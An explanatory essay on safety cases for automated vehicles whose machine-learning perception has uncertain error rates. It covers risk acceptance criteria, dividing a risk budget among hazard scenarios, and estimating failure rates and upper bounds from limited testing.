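# Managing risk when the error rates of a machine-learning component and its operating environment are uncertain

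## Why a component with unknown error rates is hard to fit into a safety case

Cars, aircraft, trains and medical devices increasingly contain software that was trained on data instead of programmed line by line. To build a pedestrian detector, for example, developers typically train a neural network on a large set of camera images in which people have drawn boxes around the pedestrians. The trained network finds most pedestrians in new images. The manufacturer has to show that the car is safe even though nobody knows exactly how many pedestrians the detector will miss, or how often the car will meet the light and weather in which it misses more.

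*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument rests on evidence, such as test results and field data, and on openly stated assumptions. Safety cases now matter a good deal to regulators. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A commentary on the draft by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), calls the safety case "the organizing mechanism" for the manufacturer's demonstration of safety.

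*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as expected harm, which depends on how often people get hurt and how badly. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but has to take over when the car prompts them. BMW's system does this in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues say they made their examples somewhat less realistic, particularly in the numbers, so that the method would be easier to follow.

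The "certain conditions" are called the operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines it as the operating conditions a driving system is specifically designed for, including weather, place, time of day and road features. Werling and colleagues give the example of a traffic-jam system that works on German highways by day, by night and in tunnels. It hands control back to the driver in rain, before construction sites and when the jam clears.

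### From a missed pedestrian to an injury

Suppose a person steps into the lane ahead of such a car and the camera's neural network reports an empty road. The network is a component, meaning the machine-learning part of a larger system, and its wrong output is an error. The error has not yet put anyone in danger. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, the car has a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light). These sensors work on different physical principles, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect the pedestrian. If the lidar and radar both do, the car brakes despite the camera's error.

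If the radar misses the pedestrian too, the car drives on. That failure to brake is a hazardous behaviour, an action or omission of the whole vehicle that can lead to harm in the scenario at hand. Harm is still only possible. The pedestrian may jump clear, and a collision at walking pace may leave a bruise where one at 60 km/h would kill. For short-lived scenarios like this one Werling and colleagues write the chain as a product:

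injury rate = scenario rate × probability of hazardous behaviour × probability of collision × probability of injury

The scenario rate is the number of scenarios per hour of driving, and each later probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A detector's error rate affects only the second factor, and its effect there also depends on the other sensors, so the error rate alone is a poor guide to risk. The same detector could be acceptable on a motorway where people rarely walk and unacceptable outside a school.

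A car that brakes hard for an object that is not there also creates a hazard. Werling and colleagues list some possible causes of false braking: a programming mistake that makes the software follow an empty memory reference, a flipped bit in the hardware, a wrong classification by a learned component, and a remaining inaccuracy in the filter that tracks moving objects. Safety engineering has traditionally treated these causes very differently, even though the result is the same for the driver behind.

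### Why conventional software has no accepted error rate

Safety engineers assign probabilities to random hardware failures, such as a flipped bit, but not to programming mistakes. Industry databases record how often hardware parts fail, and engineers combine these rates in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of part failures bring down the system. A programming mistake is in every copy of the software and has the same effect whenever the same conditions recur, so the obvious response to finding one is to remove it. Conventional assurance therefore regulates the effort that goes into preventing and finding faults. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, uses integrity levels that require more demanding methods of design, review and testing when a malfunction would be more dangerous.

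Aviation makes much the same distinction. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator on aircraft systems, sets probability figures for failure conditions. A catastrophic failure condition, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. For mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, the guidance uses "development assurance", a disciplined process whose rigour increases with the severity of the possible effects, because engineers cannot enumerate all the states of a complex, integrated system, or cannot run all the tests.

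The committee behind DO-178B, an older edition of the aviation software standard, looked for a way to set numerical requirements. According to a passage of the standard reproduced in the mailing-list post *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, the available methods for estimating how many errors remain after verification did not give results that the committee could trust at the level it needed, so the standard offers no guidance on software error rates. More than thirty years later, Werling and colleagues still see no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability.

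### Why learned perception does not fit

The arrangement works as long as developers can treat every error they find as a defect and resolve it. Werling and colleagues show that it fails for a requirement that looks ordinary: the system shall detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre along the road. No current perception system can do this every time, so intensive testing will always find violations. Developers can improve the system, but they can never be certain that it will meet the requirement under a new combination of conditions.

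The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that "perception systems built with ML will never be perfect". Some errors come from the signal, because a distant figure in fog or low light may be ambiguous to any observer. Others come from learning. Training data has gaps, the people who label the images make mistakes, and learning methods tend to do better on common cases at the expense of rare ones. A network may also learn to use an accidental cue, as happened with a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. Restricting a car to an operational design domain (ODD) gives only limited protection, since a car that uses a learned component to check for fog or rain will sometimes be wrong about whether it is inside its ODD.

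A missed pedestrian thus fits neither of the old categories, software defect or random hardware failure. If engineers classify it as a software defect, they commit themselves to endless repairs. Treating it like a random hardware failure, roughly as Werling and colleagues do, is more accurate, but a single failure rate from a database can't capture how perception errors depend on the weather and on how other road users move. Nor can it capture that these errors vary in degree. A late detection, for example, may still let the car lose most of its speed before a crash.

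Driver-assistance systems at lower levels of automation largely avoid this problem because a person is watching. In a lane-keeping system, for example, even an attentive driver could not control an extreme steering movement, but a simple limit on steering force prevents it without relying on perception. The car can still drift gently out of its lane, but the driver will probably correct it. The designers can therefore accept about one failure per 1,000 hours, which ordinary road tests can demonstrate. Once the driver is allowed to look away, safety depends mostly on perception.

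### What the three road-vehicle standards cover

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by hardware or software malfunctions, and assumes that the vehicle's specified behaviour is already safe. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because a sensor or algorithm has reached its performance limit, the intended function was inadequate, or somebody has misused the vehicle in a foreseeable way. The newest of the three, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers unwanted vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements, mainly machine learning. ISO already lists it for revision.

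These documents recognize the problem of imperfect perception but don't specify much of the arithmetic needed to address it. For Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down an accepted level of risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components, but Werling and colleagues find it vague on how to do this. They add that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already done it. Werling and colleagues are presenting their own framework, so they have a reason to criticize the alternatives, but Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, make a related complaint from a regulatory angle. ISO 21448 asks developers to argue that few unknown hazardous conditions remain, but it doesn't tell them how to decide how many are acceptable.

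### Three kinds of uncertainty

Developers face three kinds of uncertainty. One is model uncertainty, which means not knowing how often, and on which inputs, the component errs. For example, a team may have reliable error rates for its pedestrian detector in daylight but very little data on how well it detects people in dark coats at dusk.

Environmental uncertainty is uncertainty about which conditions the car will meet and how often. In one of BMW's hazard scenarios, a vehicle has stopped between two lanes of a traffic jam and partly blocks the path of the automated car, which has to brake for it. In Werling and colleagues' example, data from customer cars suggests one such encounter in every 50 hours of operation. This rate would be just as uncertain with a perfect detector, because it depends on how far the other vehicle must intrude before the encounter counts, and it could well be different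 on another country's roads.

Assurance uncertainty is doubt about the safety argument. The BMW framework adds up risk over a list of hazard scenarios, and Werling and colleagues concede that they know of no method that guarantees a complete list. If a scenario is missing, the total may be too low even if the estimate for every listed scenario is correct.

Burton and McDermid classify uncertainty somewhat differently. Their "technical uncertainty" is close to model uncertainty, while their "specification uncertainty" covers doubts about both the ODD and what counts as acceptably safe behaviour. Their account of assurance uncertainty is useful because it identifies where an argument can be weak. The evidence may be poor, statistically or otherwise, the reasoning from evidence to conclusion may have a gap, or the top-level claim may be the wrong one. An argument that was sound at launch can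 also become unsound as the system, the roads and public expectations change.

Some of this doubt comes from the difference between what designers intend and what they write down, which Burton and McDermid call the semantic gap. They argue that people's intentions for a system are implicit, ambiguous and more varied than any explicit specification. They attribute the gap to an unpredictable environment, an unpredictable system, and the transfer of decisions from a person who understands the context to a machine that does not. For example, everyone involved presumably wants a car to slow down for potholes. But Werling and colleagues point out that under ISO 26262, nobody will derive a safety requirement about potholes unless the initial description of the system calls for the car to adapt to bad road surfaces.

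Learning widens the gap because training data replaces much of the specification. The National Academies note that no data set can contain every combination of inputs, so this specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on the hope that the component will behave sensibly on inputs that lie between its training examples. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) start from the same difficulty in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*. They analyse the underlying causes of uncertainty in assurance arguments for autonomous AI-based systems, and ask which gaps engineers would have to close to reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. They suggest that combining several extensions to existing methods may partly reduce these gaps.

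### Randomness and ignorance

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains however much anyone knows, such as whether a pedestrian will step out in the next minute. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data or knowledge would reduce. Werling and colleagues illustrate epistemic uncertainty with the diameter of a car's wheels, which the car needs to know to measure its speed. The car has only a rough estimate just after starting, and further measurements steadily improve it.

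Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be hard to tell apart, but Werling and colleagues do not think that this matters much for calculating risk. In their example, engineers record 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, in which three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people respectively. Whether a sensor misses the next pedestrian is a matter of chance, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. The underlying probability of a miss is fixed but unknown, so the uncertainty about it is epistemic. To predict the next encounter, they average over all the values that this probability might have, giving more weight to those that fit the record better. The results are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. Each result combines both kinds of uncertainty in a single probability, and even the sensor that missed no one gets a probability above zero. However, the single figure no longer shows how uncertain the underlying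 probability was. A regulator who wants a value that the true rate is unlikely to exceed needs a separate calculation.

The distinction matters when a team decides what to do next. Most of the 1/1002 for the sensor with no misses reflects its short record. If it got through another 10,000 encounters without a miss, the same calculation would give 1/11,002, even though the sensor had not changed. For the sensor with two misses, a longer record may confirm that it overlooks about two people in a thousand. In that case more data would not lower the rate, and the team would need a better sensor or a design that tolerates the misses. BMW's developers used a sensitivity analysis, which shows how strongly each uncertain quantity affects the total risk, to choose between improving the system and collecting more data.

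Neither course removes all the uncertainty, so safety engineering has to change its aim. The National Academies observe that the discipline has traditionally tried to remove as much uncertainty as possible, whereas a system with imperfect sensing should hedge. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down as it approaches, which may give its sensors the chance to recognise it. But a manufacturer cannot hedge sensibly, or defend the result to a regulator, without some account of how much is unknown. The remaining questions are how a safety case can express uncertainty about the component, the environment and the safety argument itself, and how the risk can be kept below a fixed limit despite that uncertainty.

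## Setting a risk budget and dividing it

A car manufacturer that wants to keep risk below a fixed limit has to put a number on the limit. This number, which safety engineers call the risk acceptance criterion, is the highest rate of harm accepted for the whole system, such as one death in a hundred million hours of driving. Engineers divide it like a budget among the dangerous scenarios, then use each scenario's share to work out how often the car may behave wrongly in that scenario. The division is mostly arithmetic, but engineers cannot find the total budget by measurement.

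### Where the total comes from

ISO 21448 lists several accepted grounds for a numerical criterion. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) names four: "as low as reasonably practicable", "at least as good overall", minimum endogenous mortality and positive risk balance. These rest on different ideas of what makes a risk acceptable and can give different limits for the same car.

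Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses an approach called "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* divides risk into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are ALARP. In the middle region, Risktec explains, a company may leave out a safety measure if its cost is disproportionate to the benefit. A carmaker would therefore have to keep adding measures, such as another sensor, until the next one cost far too much for the harm it prevented. Someone still has to decide where the regions begin and end, and how much money is too much to spend on preventing a death. Those decisions cannot be settled by copying figures from another industry. HSE itself does not hold every industry to exactly the same limits as nuclear power,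 because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

The French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB) requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the comparable systems already in use. European railway companies may also justify the risk of a change by comparison with similar systems, or else by following codes of practice or making an explicit estimate. van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough*, points out that this method deals with changes to something that exists and assumes that the current situation is safe. Users of GAMAB have to judge whether that assumption holds and which existing system is similar enough. For the first car of a new kind, the only similar system may be a car with a human driver.

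The minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) method starts from the death rate in the age group least likely to die. Werling and colleagues put this at 2×10⁻⁴ per year and allow a new technology to add a twentieth of it, or one death per 100,000 people per year. Assuming that a person uses the car for 400 hours a year, they get a limit of 2.5×10⁻⁸ per hour. At 800 hours a year, the limit would be half as high. The twentieth is a convention, and somebody has to choose the number of hours. The method also doesn't account for how safe ordinary driving is.

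A positive risk balance makes that comparison directly. Switching the system on must, on average, reduce risk compared with human driving. Werling and colleagues add a safety factor greater than 1:

safety factor × injury rate of the system < injury rate of human drivers

The inequality must hold separately for injuries of any severity, for severe or worse injuries, and for deaths. In their simplified example, accident statistics show 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of manual driving. The human rate of severe or worse injury is therefore 150 in 10⁹ hours, or 1.5×10⁻⁷ per hour, and the rate of death is 10⁻⁸ per hour. A safety factor of 2 would limit the automated car to 7.5×10⁻⁸ severe or worse injuries and 5×10⁻⁹ deaths per hour.

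Some margin is necessary because the human baseline is uncertain. If a billion hours of driving produced ten deaths, another billion hours of the same driving could easily produce six or fifteen by chance. The size of the margin and the choice of crashes to count are both matters of judgment. Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause and the system can't prevent. If the human figure includes such collisions, the comparison unfairly favors the machine.

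The baseline also has to come from similar driving conditions. Werling and colleagues note that a manufacturer who restricts the car to easier conditions may face a stricter limit, because human drivers also crash less often in those conditions.

Whether a risk counts as acceptable can depend heavily on the choice of method. In the example, the MEM limit of 2.5×10⁻⁸ deaths per hour is two and a half times the human rate, so a car could meet it and still kill more people than the drivers it replaced. The comparison is rough because MEM limits an individual's risk, while the accident figure counts everyone killed per hour of driving.

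### Who should decide

DNV, a company that advises on industrial risk, says in its guide *Risk criteria* that the numerical values of risk criteria are "the organisation's own judgement", which technical advice can guide but not determine. Similarly, under European Regulation 2022/1426 on automated vehicles, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, as Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Management Core*. But they think that defining these criteria involves negotiation on a societal level.

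The law does narrow the choice. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules in force. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping and the EU regulation both treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than in "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires a minister to set safety principles, which must bring automated vehicles at least to the level of careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than the average driver and harder to express as a number, because national accident figures include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A manufacturer with a positive risk balance against national statistics may therefore not meet the legal standard.

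German rules are less consistent. Nolte and colleagues find that one passage requires an automated vehicle only to be statistically as good as human drivers, while another requires tests to show that it is better. Other passages require the authorities to withdraw a permit if they cannot rule out danger to life. Taken literally, those passages would set the risk budget at zero and keep every automated vehicle off the road.

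Warg, Johansson and colleagues, several of whom worked for companies developing automated vehicles, describe what is safe enough as an open question in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (2020). They expect society and customers to set a political upper limit on the accepted risk. There is a good argument for giving this decision to a public authority. Pedestrians share the risk from an automated car without the convenience of riding in it, while the manufacturer has to pay to meet a strict limit and may profit from a loose one. Engineers can advise on what they can build and demonstrate, but this expertise gives them no special authority to decide how many deaths other people should accept.

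### When the average hides who gets hurt

A positive risk balance concerns what *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) calls macroscopic risk, the average risk that a new technology poses to society. This average can fall while some people become less safe. Suppose a billion hours of human driving kills 8 car occupants and 2 pedestrians. Automated driving that kills 1 occupant and 4 pedestrians in the same time halves total deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. It would still pass the test with any safety factor below 2.

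Warg and colleagues raise a more extreme case. If designers found it harder to make a car avoid children than adults, they could in principle assign all the accepted deaths to collisions with children. Warg and colleagues think people would hardly accept this, even if the total number of deaths were far below that caused by human drivers. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* also recognises that society may want to control risks that offend its sense of equity and fairness.

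ISO 21448 requires the remaining risk to be below the acceptance criterion, and it also requires that there be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users" (quoted by Putze and colleagues). To meet the second requirement, a manufacturer could set limits for groups such as pedestrians, cyclists and children in addition to the overall limit. This would be particularly useful for learned components, because people who rarely appear in the training data, such as wheelchair users, may face a much higher risk than the average.

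Each group limit is smaller than the total and needs its own evidence, which is hardest to collect for people the car rarely encounters. Group limits also work only for groups that engineers can identify. Warg and colleagues give the example of pedestrians with haemophilia. A collision is especially dangerous for them, but no perception system could be required to recognise them.

### Dividing the total among scenarios

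To divide the budget, engineers reverse Werling and colleagues' formula for the injury rate in a short-lived scenario. They fix the injury rate they will accept from the scenario, estimate the other factors, and solve for the probability of hazardous behaviour:

permitted probability of hazardous behaviour = accepted injury rate ÷ (scenario rate × probability of collision × probability of injury)

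In the traffic-jam example, the automated car meets a partly blocked lane about once in 50 hours, or 0.02 times per hour. Werling and colleagues define the scenario so that a collision is certain if the car does not react. They estimate from statistics on similar crashes that the collision has a 0.1 probability of being fatal. A car that never reacted would therefore cause 0.02 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 deaths per hour, or one every 500 hours.

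Werling and colleagues allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human rate for all fatal crashes in their example. The permitted probability of failing to react is then:

10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5×10⁻⁷

The car is allowed to fail in one encounter out of two million. With one encounter every 50 hours, that is one failure in 100 million hours, and one failure in ten kills someone. This limit applies to the whole system, including sensors, software and brakes. Nobody could stage enough encounters on a test track to demonstrate that failure rate directly, which is one reason Werling and colleagues turn to redundant sensors.

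The limit is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, so uncertainty about the environment makes it uncertain how good the component has to be. For example, if the car met a partly blocked lane every 25 hours instead of every 50, the permitted probability would fall to 2.5×10⁻⁷.

Werling and colleagues treat a falling tree very differently. They assume one report of a tree falling onto a German motorway every ten years, and double the rate to one every five years to be cautious. The car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, so a tree endangers it only by falling into the gap between them. They estimate 6×10⁻⁹ such events per hour, allowing for the number of lanes, the size of the gap and the usual speed in traffic jams. They then assume that the car never reacts, that a collision always follows, and that one collision in ten causes severe or worse injury. The resulting rate is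 6×10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which they accept without requiring the car to do anything about falling trees.

The tree figure counts severe or worse injuries, so it should be compared with the human rate of 1.5×10⁻⁷, not with the fatality budget for the blocked lane. It is only 0.4% of that rate but still counts towards the total, and 250 accepted risks of the same size would equal the entire human rate.

Some hazards do not arise from brief encounters. A car may follow a truck for an hour, and at any moment it might brake too little or even accelerate. For such continuous operation, the formula for the injury rate changes to:

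injury rate = share of driving time × rate of hazardous behaviour × probability of collision × probability of injury

The hourly rate now applies to the dangerous behaviour instead of the scenario. Suppose that the car spends a quarter of its time behind trucks, with the same budget and the same probabilities of collision and death as in the blocked lane. The dangerous behaviour may then occur at most 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.25 × 1 × 0.1) = 4×10⁻⁸ times per hour, or once in 25 million hours. Werling and colleagues always set a safety requirement for a continuous hazard, because such scenarios take up so much of the driving time.

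Dividing the risk budget early can show that a function should not be built, because the calculation sometimes produces a limit that the planned sensors cannot realistically meet. Werling and colleagues describe a car that was supposed to change lanes by itself. In their example, the permitted failure rate looks unrealistically low, so they advise against the function and remove it from the product.

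### Where the division can go wrong

The formula multiplies averages, which Werling and colleagues warn is safe only if the factors do not rise and fall together. High speed, for example, can make a detector's warning come too late and also make the crash more severe. Suppose that half of the blocked-lane encounters happen at low speed, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ and a 0.01 chance of death in a collision. In the other half, at high speed, the figures are 9×10⁻⁷ and 0.19. The averages are 5×10⁻⁷ and 0.1, as in the budget, but nearly all the deaths happen at high speed, and the true rate is about 1.7×10⁻⁹ per hour, about 70% over the limit. Werling and colleagues suggest using cautious estimates, building a more detailed model, or splitting the scenario into smaller ones.

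Putze and colleagues find related problems in the example calculation in ISO 21448, which also multiplies a rate of hazardous behaviour by three probabilities. In the example's notation, each probability depends only on the previous step, but the chance of a severe injury may also depend on what the car did earlier. The example also assumes that one hazardous behaviour causes all the harm. Putze and colleagues describe ice plates that fall from a truck and injure people in the automated car behind it. The injury could occur because the car was following too closely or because it swerved badly when the ice began to fall. If engineers gave the whole budget for this injury to each cause, they would permit twice the intended risk.

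Putze and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all known chains from trigger to harm, with each step conditional on everything before it. If the list of chains is complete, this sum is an upper bound on the probability of harm. It can be too high because it counts an accident twice when two chains occur together. ISO 26262 has no such sum. According to Werling and colleagues, its tables imply a limit that is the same for every hazard, however many hazards there are.

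Their last main objection is that some of the factors the standard assumes to be "known from field data" depend on the car itself. A system that works only in traffic jams always has another vehicle in front, so it will be behind a truck more often than an ordinary car is. A route planner that prefers motorways also changes how often the car is behind a truck. Data from human driving, or from an earlier version of the system, may therefore give the wrong scenario rate.

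### Setting limits by consequence

Warg and colleagues address this difficulty by starting from the outcomes. They consider a fault that leaves a car with weak brakes. For a human driver who expects full braking, the danger depends on how often traffic requires a hard stop. An automated car that detects its weak brakes can slow down and keep more distance, so hard stops become rare. The frequency of dangerous situations therefore depends partly on the design, and engineers who treat it as a fixed input risk circular reasoning.

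Their quantitative risk norm therefore sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence. They illustrate it with three classes of injury and three for lesser events, such as damaged bodywork or a frightened pedestrian. Next they sort all possible incidents into types, such as a collision with a pedestrian at less than 10 km/h. Each type contributes to one or more classes. For every class of consequence, the contributions have to satisfy:

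sum of the frequencies contributed by all incident types ≤ accepted frequency for the class

In one of their made-up examples, 70% of low-speed collisions with pedestrians cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. If the manufacturer allowed ten such collisions in some period, seven would count against the light-injury limit and three against the moderate-injury limit. If the other incident types left room for only two moderate injuries, the manufacturer would have to cut the allowance to six collisions, even if plenty of room remained for light injuries. The allowance for each incident type becomes a safety goal to keep incidents of that type below the allowed frequency.

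With this method, the list of goals can be complete by definition, because engineers can divide collisions by the other party and the impact speed so that every conceivable collision fits a category. A list of scenarios cannot be guaranteed complete in this way. Completeness is still a problem when engineers have to show that the car meets the goals, because a test programme can miss the situation that causes most of the collisions.

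*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) applies the norm to pedestrians. It sets a minimum average time between impacts for each range of impact speed, using Swedish injury data and an estimate of hours driven. It also assumes that a pedestrian appears in the car's path once every 1,000 hours on urban roads with a speed of 50 km/h and once every 10,000 hours on those with a speed of 70 km/h. Dividing the time between pedestrians by the required time between impacts gives the share of encounters that may end in an impact.

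| Impact speed (km/h) | Required average time between impacts (hours) | Permitted share of encounters, 50 km/h road | Permitted share of encounters, 70 km/h road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 to 20 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 20 to 30 | 10,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 to 40 | 100,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Over 40 | 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

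The limits can determine how fast the car may drive. Krook and colleagues describe a car travelling at 60 km/h on the faster road that collides, at between 10 and 20 km/h, with 5% of the pedestrians it encounters. That means one such collision every 200,000 hours, but the norm requires at least a million hours between them, so the car has to slow down. Because the norm applies to each type of road separately, a manufacturer cannot offset a poor record in town with an excellent one on motorways, which removes one way an average can hide an unfair distribution.

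Krook and colleagues then divide the permitted probability among the parts of the car that sense, plan and act. They use a formal proof, checked by computer, that the car in their model can hit a pedestrian only if at least one part violates its specification. If sensing is allowed to violate its specification in at most 0.6% of encounters, and planning and acting in at most 0.2% each, a collision can occur in at most 1% of encounters. This limit holds even if the failures are related, because overlapping failures can only reduce the total.

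The proof does not determine how large each share should be. Krook and colleagues say they assigned the shares arbitrarily, checking only that the sum stayed within the limit. The proof also assumes a maximum pedestrian speed, which they do not verify. In a real project, it would make sense to give the largest share to the part that is hardest to improve, which will often be learned perception.

*A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, later extended the norm so that the car checks whether it is meeting it while driving. In their case study, a pedestrian may step into the road while another vehicle follows the car. Hard braking protects the pedestrian but may cause a rear-end collision. If no vehicle is behind it, the car can brake harder, which makes it easier to avoid the pedestrian.

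### Moving budget and keeping a reserve

The first division of a risk budget is a guess. Werling and colleagues assign provisional shares at the start of a project and expect to move some of them between scenarios once they know how well the system performs. For example, making the car more likely to brake for a blocked lane may also make it brake more often for objects that are not there. The best balance between failing to brake and braking needlessly depends on measurements that nobody has at the start. If one share falls by as much as another rises, the total risk stays within the limit. Warg and colleagues similarly propose one norm for a range of vehicles, with shares that may differ from model to model.

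Such transfers have limits, as Werling and colleagues acknowledge. A scenario has budget to spare only if its risk is lower than expected. An estimate may be low only because the team has collected little data, in which case there is no spare budget to transfer. A transfer can also change who bears the risk. Moving budget from rear-end collisions to collisions with pedestrians may leave the total the same, but it makes pedestrians worse off. The limit for each group of road users should therefore stay fixed when budget moves between scenarios.

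The list of scenarios may be incomplete, so no division of the budget can be final. Werling and colleagues nevertheless regard the process as complete when the risk over all the scenarios falls to the acceptance criterion. If the known scenarios use up the whole budget, any overlooked one takes the car over the limit. A manufacturer can guard against this by leaving part of the budget unassigned. With the earlier example's limit of 5×10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a reserve of one fifth would leave 4×10⁻⁹ for the known hazards, and a quarter of that would go to the blocked lane.

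The size of such a reserve is hard to justify because it depends on hazards that nobody has identified. If test drives still reveal new scenarios every week, a fifth may be far too little. The safety factor is not a good substitute either, because a manufacturer that has promised to be twice as safe as human drivers breaks that promise if overlooked hazards use up the difference.

The greater danger is that developers adjust the shares, and eventually the total, until the car they have built passes. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman described something similar at NASA in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that the criteria for certifying flights often developed "a gradually decreasing strictness". People altered them, often with apparently logical arguments, so that they could still certify flights in time. They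 also argued that a risk was acceptable because earlier flights had taken it without a failure. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers.

A carmaker under pressure to launch could make its car easier to approve by choosing a more favourable group of human drivers for the baseline, reducing the safety factor, using up the reserve, or assuming that collisions are less often fatal. It could also narrow the definition of a blocked lane so that fewer encounters count, which is harmless only if the excluded encounters are counted under another scenario. New evidence may justify any of these changes, but a series of changes that all favour approval is a warning sign.

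One safeguard is to fix the total risk budget and the limits for groups of road users before the results are in, and to have someone outside the development team approve later changes. Nolte and colleagues recommend that regulators encourage developers to document the reasons for their trade-offs. A record of a budget transfer should include the old and new shares, the evidence for the change, and who faces more risk. A regulator could then tell whether a share grew because the team learned something about the traffic or because the detector had missed its target.

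## Estimating an error rate from a limited number of tests

The car in the traffic jam must not fail to brake for a partly blocked lane in more than one in two million encounters, a probability of 5×10⁻⁷. To check this, engineers can run it through many such encounters and count the failures. Another round of the same tests would probably give a slightly different count, so they have to work out how high the true failure rate could be, given the failures they saw.

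### From a count to a rate

Suppose a pedestrian detector makes k errors in n independent trials, each with the same unknown error probability p. The simplest estimate of p is the observed rate, k/n, which works well when there are plenty of errors to count. But if the detector makes no errors, the estimate is zero whether there were ten trials or ten million. Werling and colleagues warn against using the observed rate carelessly in further calculations, because it doesn't account for how little data there may be.

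An upper bound does take account of it. To find the exact 95% bound, engineers look for the error rate at which a result as good as theirs, with k errors or fewer, would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. They solve this equation for p:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials go wrong. In the earlier example, three sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 people in 1,000 encounters, so their upper bounds are about 3.0, 4.7 and 6.3 misses per thousand. When there are no errors, the equation simplifies to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and the upper bound is very close to 3/n. For 99% confidence it is about 4.6/n.

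Bayesian statistics takes another route. The engineers first describe what they believe about p with a probability distribution, called the prior, and then update it with the test results. If their prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the average of the updated distribution is:

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This formula produced the earlier predictions for the three sensors. It gives one half before any test and moves towards the observed rate as results come in. For a component that works continuously, Werling and colleagues count the failures k over an operating time T and estimate the failure rate as (k + 1)/T. In their example, software that estimates the lane's position runs for 2,000 hours without a failure, so the estimated rate is 5×10⁻⁴ failures per hour. The 95% upper bound is three times as high.

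The Bayesian mean is the probability that the next trial will go wrong, given the prior and the results so far. The upper bound concerns the underlying rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that a 95% bound means a system with a higher rate would have had at most a 5% chance of doing so well. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the true rate lies below the bound. If a supplier submitted 1,000 detectors that were all slightly worse than the limit, about 50 would pass despite being too bad.

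Engineers need a prior to calculate the probability that the error rate is below a given value. With a uniform prior, reaching 95% probability takes one fewer error-free trial than reaching 95% confidence. Because the numbers of trials are so close, engineers can easily forget that probability and confidence mean different things.

### Whether to compare the mean or the upper bound

For the blocked lane, the choice makes a large difference to the size of the test.

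| Failures observed | Trials needed for the Bayesian mean to meet 5×10⁻⁷ | Trials needed for the 95% upper bound | Trials needed for the 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 million | 6.0 million | 9.2 million |
| 1 | 4.0 million | 9.5 million | 13.3 million |
| 2 | 6.0 million | 12.6 million | 16.8 million |

The mean is the natural choice for adding up risk over many scenarios, because risk is expected harm and expected values add correctly even when the scenarios are related. But even when the mean is within the budget, there can be a considerable chance that the true rate exceeds the budget. After 2 million encounters without a failure, the uniform prior still gives a 37% probability that the true rate exceeds 5×10⁻⁷, and a 5% probability that it exceeds three times that. A bigger fleet doesn't average out this uncertainty, because every car runs the same software.

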